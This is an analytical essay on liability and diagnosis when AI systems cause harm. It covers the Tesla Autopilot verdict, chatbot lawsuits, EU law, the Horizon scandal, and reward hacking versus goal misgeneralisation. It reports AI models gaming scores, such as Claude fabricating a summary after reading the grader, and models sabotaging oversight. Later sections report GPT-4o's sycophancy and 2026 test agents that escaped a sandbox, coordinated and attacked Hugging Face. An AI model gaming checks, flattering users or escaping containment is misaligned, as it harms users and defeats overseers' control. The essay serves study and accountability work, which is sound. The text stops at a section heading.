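On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

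Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims a jury should hear. She recorded that the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but neither braked nor sounded an alert. She also treated as undisputed that the car kept steering, "as designed", while McGee pressed the accelerator.

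The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the one Tesla had intended to build. They asked Bloom to keep the manufacturing claim open anyway, because experts had not settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI. She called this argument "specious" and dismissed the claim. She also dismissed the misrepresentation claim, because Benavides and Angulo had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

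The design claim went to trial. Florida uses two tests for design defects. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favor of the *risk-utility test*, which, like the Restatement's test, depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative design.

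Tesla's intentions hardly matter under the consumer-expectation test, since ordinary consumers have never seen the specification. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. His belief alone doesn't establish what ordinary consumers expect, but Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of people thought "Autopilot" meant a car could drive itself.

For the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs proposed three alternatives. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in a motion it filed after the trial:

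| Alleged defect | Alternative | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for | *Geofencing*, which restricts a function to certain places | Only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had it in 2019, a Cadillac built for hands-free driving |
| The car judged attention by hands on the wheel | A camera facing the driver | Only four models had one, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
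| The car did not brake or warn for the parked SUV | Emergency braking for objects outside the lane | No car in 2019 could have prevented this crash, and such braking would cause more false alarms |

Tesla's answer on braking is strong. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The car detected the SUV, but Tesla said it did so in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car.

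Tesla's answer on geofencing is weaker. A Florida jury must consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was made, and what most manufacturers did is only indirect evidence of what was possible. Tesla's car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could distinguish between kinds of road. Tesla's better argument was that geofencing might have made drivers less safe overall by removing a useful feature on many roads. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that this trade-off was unreasonable.

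### Did the design cause the crash?

A builder is liable for a defective design only if the defect helped cause the injury. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had watched the road and that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

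Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs' evidence suggested that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and used Autopilot again. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

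This supports the claim about driver monitoring more than the claim about braking. If Autopilot had stayed off after repeated strikeouts, McGee would have had to steer while he looked for the phone. He might still have crashed, but reaching for the floor would have been harder. The plaintiffs had to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but they did not need to exclude every other possibility.

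### The warnings

A product that works as designed, and is reasonably designed, can still be defective if its maker failed to warn of its dangers. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and she left that to the jury.

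She then separated instructions from warnings. The car's display showed McGee instructions to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but no warning that he could otherwise injure or kill someone. The owner's manual contained that warning, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, that usually defeats a claim about inadequate warnings, though the law makes an exception when the manufacturer's choices keep someone from reading a warning. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, said the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen.

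Builders who say that a system stayed within its disclosed limits therefore have to show that the manual stated those limits accurately, and they may also have to show that the information was likely to reach the people who needed it.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. Marquette University Law School reports that it assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla owed a third of the compensation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, for example, and Tesla's share was $23.1 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Benavides's estate was due another $19.5 million, and the two plaintiffs would split $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

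Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Among other things, it argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself owed, or about $128 million. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

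Tesla then took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups backed Tesla in July, objecting that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla blamed McGee's recklessness, and neither side's case relied on a malfunction.

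### Compliance with regulations

Builders often add that their product met every regulation. American courts usually treat this as evidence in the builder's favour, but not as a complete defence. Under the Restatement, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses, but a jury can still find a defect in a product that complies. Compliance is not conclusive because regulators often set minimum standards and can miss a danger, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

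Some states give compliance more weight. In Florida, a product that met the relevant safety rules is presumed not to be defective, but the plaintiff can rebut this. A federal regulation occasionally blocks a claim completely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that a driver could not sue over a 1987 car that lacked an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several kinds of restraint.

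Compliance is weak evidence of safety when no rule covers the subject. Tesla pointed out that the plaintiffs had not identified any driver-monitoring regulation it had broken. That would be more persuasive if regulators had considered how cars should monitor drivers and approved Tesla's method.

The claim can matter more when a jury is considering punitive damages. Florida allows them against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, the lawsuit over the 2019 crash in Delray Beach. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom let the Benavides jury consider punitive damages because the plaintiffs in that case had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it,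 particularly the NTSB's earlier recommendation to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

It seems sensible to punish a company less when it followed the rules and knew of no further danger, even if its product turns out to be defective. Compliance is a weaker excuse once investigators have told the company about the danger.

### When the plaintiffs say it worked as designed

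Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with the chatbot. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. They also allege that it was working exactly as designed, because OpenAI had built it to keep users engaged and to validate what they said.

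In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, since its terms barred people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts come from the parties' filings, so neither is a finding of fact.

The Raines, rather than OpenAI, say that ChatGPT worked as designed, which reverses the usual roles. They have good reason to say so, because a rare glitch would be harder to blame on OpenAI's choices. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which suggests that the system sometimes failed to do what OpenAI wanted. But a weakness that affects long conversations in general can still be a design defect if OpenAI could reasonably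 have foreseen and reduced it.

Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes another California suit against OpenAI, over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son. A state court consolidated that suit with a dozen others against the company. In April 2026 a federal judge let a related suit by the son's estate proceed at the same time because he found the two cases different enough. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

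Plaintiffs in such cases may also have to show that a chatbot is a product, because American product liability law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, to proceed where they concerned the design of its app and not the ideas the app expressed.

### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 broadens the term "product" to include software, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products therefore remain under the previous rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

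Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable uses and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. They do not have to decide whether a fault lay in manufacture or design, so "it behaved as designed" does not defeat a whole category of claim, whereas in the United States it does.

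The directive also addresses the problem that builders hold most of the evidence. Suppose a robotic lawnmower injures a toddler sitting on the grass. The builder says the mower behaved as designed, because its sensors detect only objects taller than 50 centimetres. If the family presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

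The family must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the mower was defective if:

- the builder fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the mower broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove one and the family shows that a defect is likely. The builder can rebut any of these presumptions. Proof that the mower behaved as designed would rebut the presumption about malfunctions, but not the others. If the builder relied on the mower's design, it would also have trouble explaining why the design documents were irrelevant.

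National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) notes that member states have two years to write the directive into national law. National courts will then have to decide what counts as "excessively difficult", and a narrow reading would leave many families with the ordinary burden of proof.

Builders can still use a state-of-the-art defence, but they have to prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder than showing that competitors sold similar products. The mower's builder would surely fail, because people have long known that toddlers sit on grass. The relevant period also continues after the sale for as long as the builder controls the product, for example through software updates. Member states can restrict the defence in some circumstances. However, a court cannot call a product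 defective solely because a better one exists, which gives builders some protection against hindsight.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by incorrectly entered data.

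The Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting software in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

A sub-postmaster who blamed the Horizon software had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, held the technical records. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

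A shortfall reported by even very reliable software can be poor evidence of theft. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 12, half of the shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A general presumption of reliability does not account for this, because prosecutors select the cases in which something looks wrong.

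The presumption was one of several causes of the convictions. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew, though the existing rules allowed it to. Restoring the old requirement might not have prevented the convictions, because prosecutors had often satisfied it with a routine statement from someone who knew little about the software.

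In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. It wanted to exclude everyday material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any new rule, so that prosecutors would not need an expert for each item. The consultation closed that April with the presumption still in force.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Peter Ladkin, proposed an alternative in 2020. Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, security audits and history of changes. If those documents raised doubts about the system, they would also have to prove that the record was reliable. Under this proposal, a sub-postmaster could have seen Horizon's error log before deciding how to plead.

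## How is a wrong specification told from a misaligned goal in trained AI?

An expert with Horizon's source code could, in principle, trace a false shortfall to the lines that produced it. Nobody can do that with a chatbot, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Engineers choose examples and scores, and a training program uses them to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. When such a model does harm, its "design" could mean any of three things:

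- *The document of intended behaviour.* OpenAI, for instance, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should act.
- *The training signal.* This is the score given to the model's outputs during training. Outputs with high scores become more likely, and outputs with low scores become less likely.
- *The learned behaviour.* This is what the model does once people use it.

A model can earn high scores for something the document forbids. It can also learn behaviour that neither the document nor the scores favoured.

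Ortega and Maini, of the AI company DeepMind, named similar layers in 2018. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is what the designer implements, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates these with a robot that should ideally move a mug within a certain time and without breaking anything. The designer might implement a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula has no penalty for damaging the mug, so a robot that slams it down in the right spot could still score well.

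A training signal is also a looser standard than a lift or aircraft specification. A lift's specification states what the controller must do for each input, so an engineer can check whether it did. A training signal only ranks outputs as better or worse, and a model can have an excellent average score and still respond terribly to a few inputs.

Builders train large models in several stages, with different training signals. A model might learn first to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, then to refuse dangerous requests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the result as a blend of partly conflicting objectives.

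### When the training signal is wrong

In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies its objective as written but fails to achieve the intended purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student copying another student's homework to get the right answers.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

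OpenAI had assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. The agent was very good at what the reward measured, so more training with the same reward would not have taught it to finish. Animals also find unintended ways to earn rewards. Rudner and Toner mention a dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would get fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. It hid rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

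### When the training signal is right

DeepMind (2022) describes how a system can also come to pursue the wrong goal even when its builder has specified the right one. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not.

The standard example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained on such levels and then tested on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

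The reward was correct, because running to the end without the coin earned nothing. But during training the coin was always at the end, so an agent that ran to the end got the same reward as one that looked for the coin.

A later experiment shows how easily a success rate can hide a misaligned goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. When they moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin.

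Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training searches for settings of a model, θ, that score well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may score equally well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on chance and on what kinds of solution the model learns most easily.

One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative reward it got for each wrong sphere. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation,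 because the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles but pursued the wrong goal.

Their definition requires that the model could do the intended task but its behaviour fits some other task. It does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

### How firm is the distinction?

The boat agent and the CoinRun agent both ended up with a misaligned goal, an aim they in effect pursued but their builders did not intend. The two goals had different causes, so they need different corrections. OpenAI would have had to change what the boat agent got points for. For CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that placing the coin randomly in more of the training levels made the problem less common, without changing the reward.

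Whether a failure counts as a wrong specification or a misaligned goal also depends on what the specification includes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward. By that definition, CoinRun's specification was wrong too, because the coin was in the same place in every training level.

The narrower definition is more useful after an accident because it separates two repairs. But a correct reward would be a poor excuse for the builder, who also chose the situations in which the model learned.

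A wrong specification can also lead to a misaligned goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites experiments in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards became more likely to sabotage code or oversight in other settings. The original error was in the reward, but the later sabotage might have earned no reward.

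### Recent models

Language models show both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The feedback rewarded convincing answers even though the evaluators wanted correct ones.

Shah and colleagues found a small case of misgeneralisation in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They showed it ten examples of how to work out expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

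Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a sales agent could reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, one test for a program required a wrong result, so only a faulty program could pass every test. Every model exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two of Anthropic's Claude models least often. Newer models have since replaced these and may exploit scoring at different rates.

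They also compared four pairs of models before and after *reasoning training*, which rewards a model for solving problems through a long written chain of thought. After the training, the rate of specification gaming was 32% to 170% higher in relative terms (a 170% increase would take a rate of 10% to 27%). On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Telling a model not to exploit the scoring, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it.

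Part of this increase may come from the models becoming more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that before the training, the models had more trouble making progress in some of the complicated settings, so they had less opportunity to cheat.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain every violation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in one benchmark, some agents recognised they were violating a constraint and went ahead.

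### Four checks

After a harmful act by a trained model, investigators can try to find the source of the behaviour with four checks:

1. Score the act under the training signal, and compare it with what the model should have done.
2. Find out whether the training included situations like this one.
3. Re-run the case many times with one factor changed.
4. Inspect the model's written reasoning and, if possible, its internal workings.

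The first two work best together:

| | Training included such situations | Training did not include them |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful act scores higher | The signal probably taught the model to do it | The signal is wrong here, but the model must have learned the behaviour elsewhere |
| The harmful act scores lower | Training failed to remove the behaviour, or something else went wrong | Goal misgeneralisation is likely if the model was able to do the right thing |

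Scoring is easy in CoinRun, where anyone can see whether the agent got the coin. For chatbots, builders often use a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its predictions may be unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data. If investigators use it to score the chatbot's behavior after an accident, a high score therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot ever received such a score in training.

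Shah and colleagues show how to test whether training coverage was the problem. In one of their games, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection but earned nothing for them. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games, even after it had destroyed the monsters. It had rarely seen a world without monsters during training. Another agent, trained with the same rewards on 100-step games, switched to apples almost exactly as it should.

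The third check can follow a test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who gave an email assistant a message recommending that the user replace either their Slack assistant or the email assistant itself. If a model hides the message about replacing itself more often, a general dislike of software recommendations cannot explain the difference. Investigators need many repetitions because a model's answers vary from run to run. Three bad answers in ten runs against one in ten could easily be chance, but the same rates over 1,000 runs each are very unlikely to be.

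A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether the fault was a wrong specification or a misaligned goal. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a test in which an OpenAI agent planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. If builders penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating without writing about it.

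Better supervision during training may not remove the need for these checks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

### A worked example

In an invented case, an airline's AI agent handles refunds. The payment system returns an error code, but the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way and closes the request. The log shows the error, the false message and the closure.

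Two explanations fit this log. The airline may have rewarded the agent whenever a customer left the chat satisfied, without checking whether the money arrived. Or it may have rewarded only refunds that the bank confirmed, but trained the agent with a payment system that never failed. In that case, whenever the agent sent the message and closed the request during training, the customer would also have received the refund.

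The investigator first uses the training reward to score the false message and the correct response, which was to pass the request to a member of staff. If the false message gets 0.9 points and the correct response gets 0.4, that suggests the reward was wrong. If the false message gets 0 and the correct response gets 0.5, the reward was right.

She then searches the training records for failed payments. If there were 3,000, and the agent often earned points for false messages, she has probably found the source. If there were none, the agent never had a chance to learn what to do.

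Next, she runs the same conversation 200 times with the error code and 200 times with the plain sentence "The refund was not paid" in its place. Suppose the agent passes the request to staff in 20 runs with the code and 190 with the sentence. It probably didn't understand the code, and neither explanation is needed. If it sends the false message just as often in both versions, she can rule out the code as the problem.

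The best test is to retrain the agent with more failed payments and leave the reward unchanged, because the two explanations then predict opposite results:

| | The reward was wrong | The reward was right, but practice was too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the false message | Higher than the correct response | Lower than the correct response |
| Failed payments in training | Some, and false messages earned points | None, or very few |
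| After practice with more failed payments | False messages become more common | False messages become rarer |

The agent's written reasoning might not help, because it could naturally write "Confirm the refund and close the request" in either case.

### A record that fits both diagnoses

A real transcript published by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They asked models to complete a set of tasks and save the answers in a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. They told the models that a program would loosely check whether each task had an answer in the right format.

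Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, opened the file containing the scoring program, and wrote a summary of the nonexistent article. The summary earned a high score because it was in the right format.

This is specification gaming relative to the scoring program. But that program was used to test Claude, not to train it, so the transcript doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic's training may have rewarded similar tricks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic has given this as part of the reason the same model sometimes wrote code that worked only for particular tests. Alternatively, the training may have rewarded only genuine answers but used only tasks that had one, so the model may have learned to submit something for every task.

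A model might open the scoring program to look for a way to cheat or only to find out the right format, so opening it doesn't show whether the model intended to cheat.

Outsiders could repeat the test but tell Claude that a person will read every summary. If Claude then reported the missing article, its behaviour would seem to depend on what the checker can detect. That would reveal more about the aim Claude in effect pursues, but not how it acquired that aim. To find that out, somebody would have to search Anthropic's training records. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave the same question open for reasoning models in general. The models may have gamed their rewards during training, or learned to do so from training in which they behaved well.

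### Frameworks for AI incidents

Most people who study AI incidents have even less evidence than a transcript. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, developed a method called Goals, Methods and Failures for cases known mainly from news reports. An analyst first records what the system was for, which is usually obvious. The analyst then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose to infer how this system worked and what probably went wrong, and marks each label "known" or "potential".

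In their first trial, they labelled 41 incidents and gave each an average of 3.78 technical causes. They marked about 51% of all the labels as only "potential". This records uncertainty honestly, but inferring causes from earlier incidents could repeat old mistakes. If analysts wrongly blame poor training data for several translation errors, the next one will look like it has the same cause.

The labels in such databases can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database lists the timing of the risk from the CoastRunners boat as "post-deployment", although the agent was part of a research experiment.

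Ezell and colleagues focus on what investigators would need to know to do better. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- *System factors* are choices in development, such as the training data, the reward and the standing instructions that the builder gives the model.
- *Contextual factors* are conditions during use, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
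- *Cognitive errors* are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply that the model has a human-like mind.

In the airline case, the reward would be a system factor, the failed payment a contextual one, and the false message a cognitive error. The groups describe stages in one chain of causes, so finding a cognitive error doesn't clear the builder of responsibility. To trace the chain, investigators need logs of the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning, details of its tools, and a history of changes to its training. The builder alone has most of this information, and may not keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

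Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a difference between what people wanted and what they specified does not by itself show that the specification caused the harm. Suppose people would score three possible behaviours 10, 6 and 0, and the training signal scores them 21, 13 and 1. All three scores differ, but the order is the same, so a system that maximised either score would choose the same behaviour.

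The training signal has a possible defect only if some unacceptable behaviour gets the top score. Even then, the trained model may not have learned that behaviour, or another safeguard may block it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want investigators to trace each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or a combination of these, which helps protect against hindsight bias.

All these methods can still miss harm that the designer intended or didn't care about. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticise the habit of defining AI accidents as departures from the designer's intent. A face recognition system may do exactly what its designer wanted and still depend on photographs of millions of people whose privacy the designer ignored. Comparing the system's behaviour with the designer's intent would not reveal this problem.

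### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

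OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account of 2 May, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

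An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest reply 4 points and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings would look harmless separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

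The four checks give the following picture:

1. *Score.* OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the combined signal probably scored flattery too highly. It did not publish the scores of any actual replies.
2. *Coverage.* The thumbs came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the reward drew on the kind of use in which the problem appeared. OpenAI does not say how many of those conversations involved anger or impulsive decisions.
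3. *Re-runs.* OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, so something in the update was responsible. But restoring it reversed all the changes at once and could not show which of them mattered.
4. *Reasoning and internals.* OpenAI reported no findings.

A wrong training signal is therefore the best explanation, but misgeneralisation is still possible. Users may have rewarded warmth in casual conversations, where it did no harm, and the model may have extended it to people in distress. OpenAI could test this by scoring replies to distressed users under the combined signal. If honest replies scored higher, the signal was right for those conversations and the model had generalised badly. OpenAI could also retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changing nothing else.

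OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the launch, so a change could have increased it a little and still looked like an improvement. This weakens the company's finding that each change looked beneficial by itself.

Whether the model behaved as designed depends on the layer:

| Compared with | Did the updated GPT-4o match? |
|---|---|
| The Model Spec | No, it explicitly discourages sycophancy |
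| The combined training signal | Probably, on OpenAI's account |
| The tests before the launch | Generally yes, but none of them tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI's decision to release the model needs an explanation beyond the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked the update, and the company went ahead. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on such a test, so the good result was poor evidence that the reward was right.

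OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and Ezell and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. To confirm it, outside investigators would need copies of the model from before and after the update, and the weight given to each reward in both versions.

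## What did the reports on the 2026 AI agent incidents establish?

Outsiders seldom get the records they need to check a builder's diagnosis of a trained model, but in the summer of 2026 a few got at least some of them. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, had broken into the computer systems of real organisations, or tried to, during tests of their hacking skills. Their builders, independent researchers and a British government institute published accounts of what had happened.

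Each account has to explain both how an agent could reach real systems and why it attacked them once it could. If a builder says that a test was misconfigured, that explains only how the agent reached them, just as an open gate explains how a guard dog got into the street but not why it bit a postman.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, to measure everything the models could do. It relied on a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment, to keep the models off the internet.

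The agents got out through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them were also using the server as an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which lost control of parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, and it announced this the next day.

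OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both followed on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own logs and training records, including a review of millions of past runs | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
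| Who chose it | OpenAI, with outside security advisers checking key findings | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data, but the investigators could ask for more |
| Main motive of the agents | To find solutions to their tasks | To find out how the test was scored |
| Left open | How well OpenAI handles such incidents, which it was still reviewing | How training produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, and how OpenAI responded |

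### What the investigators could see

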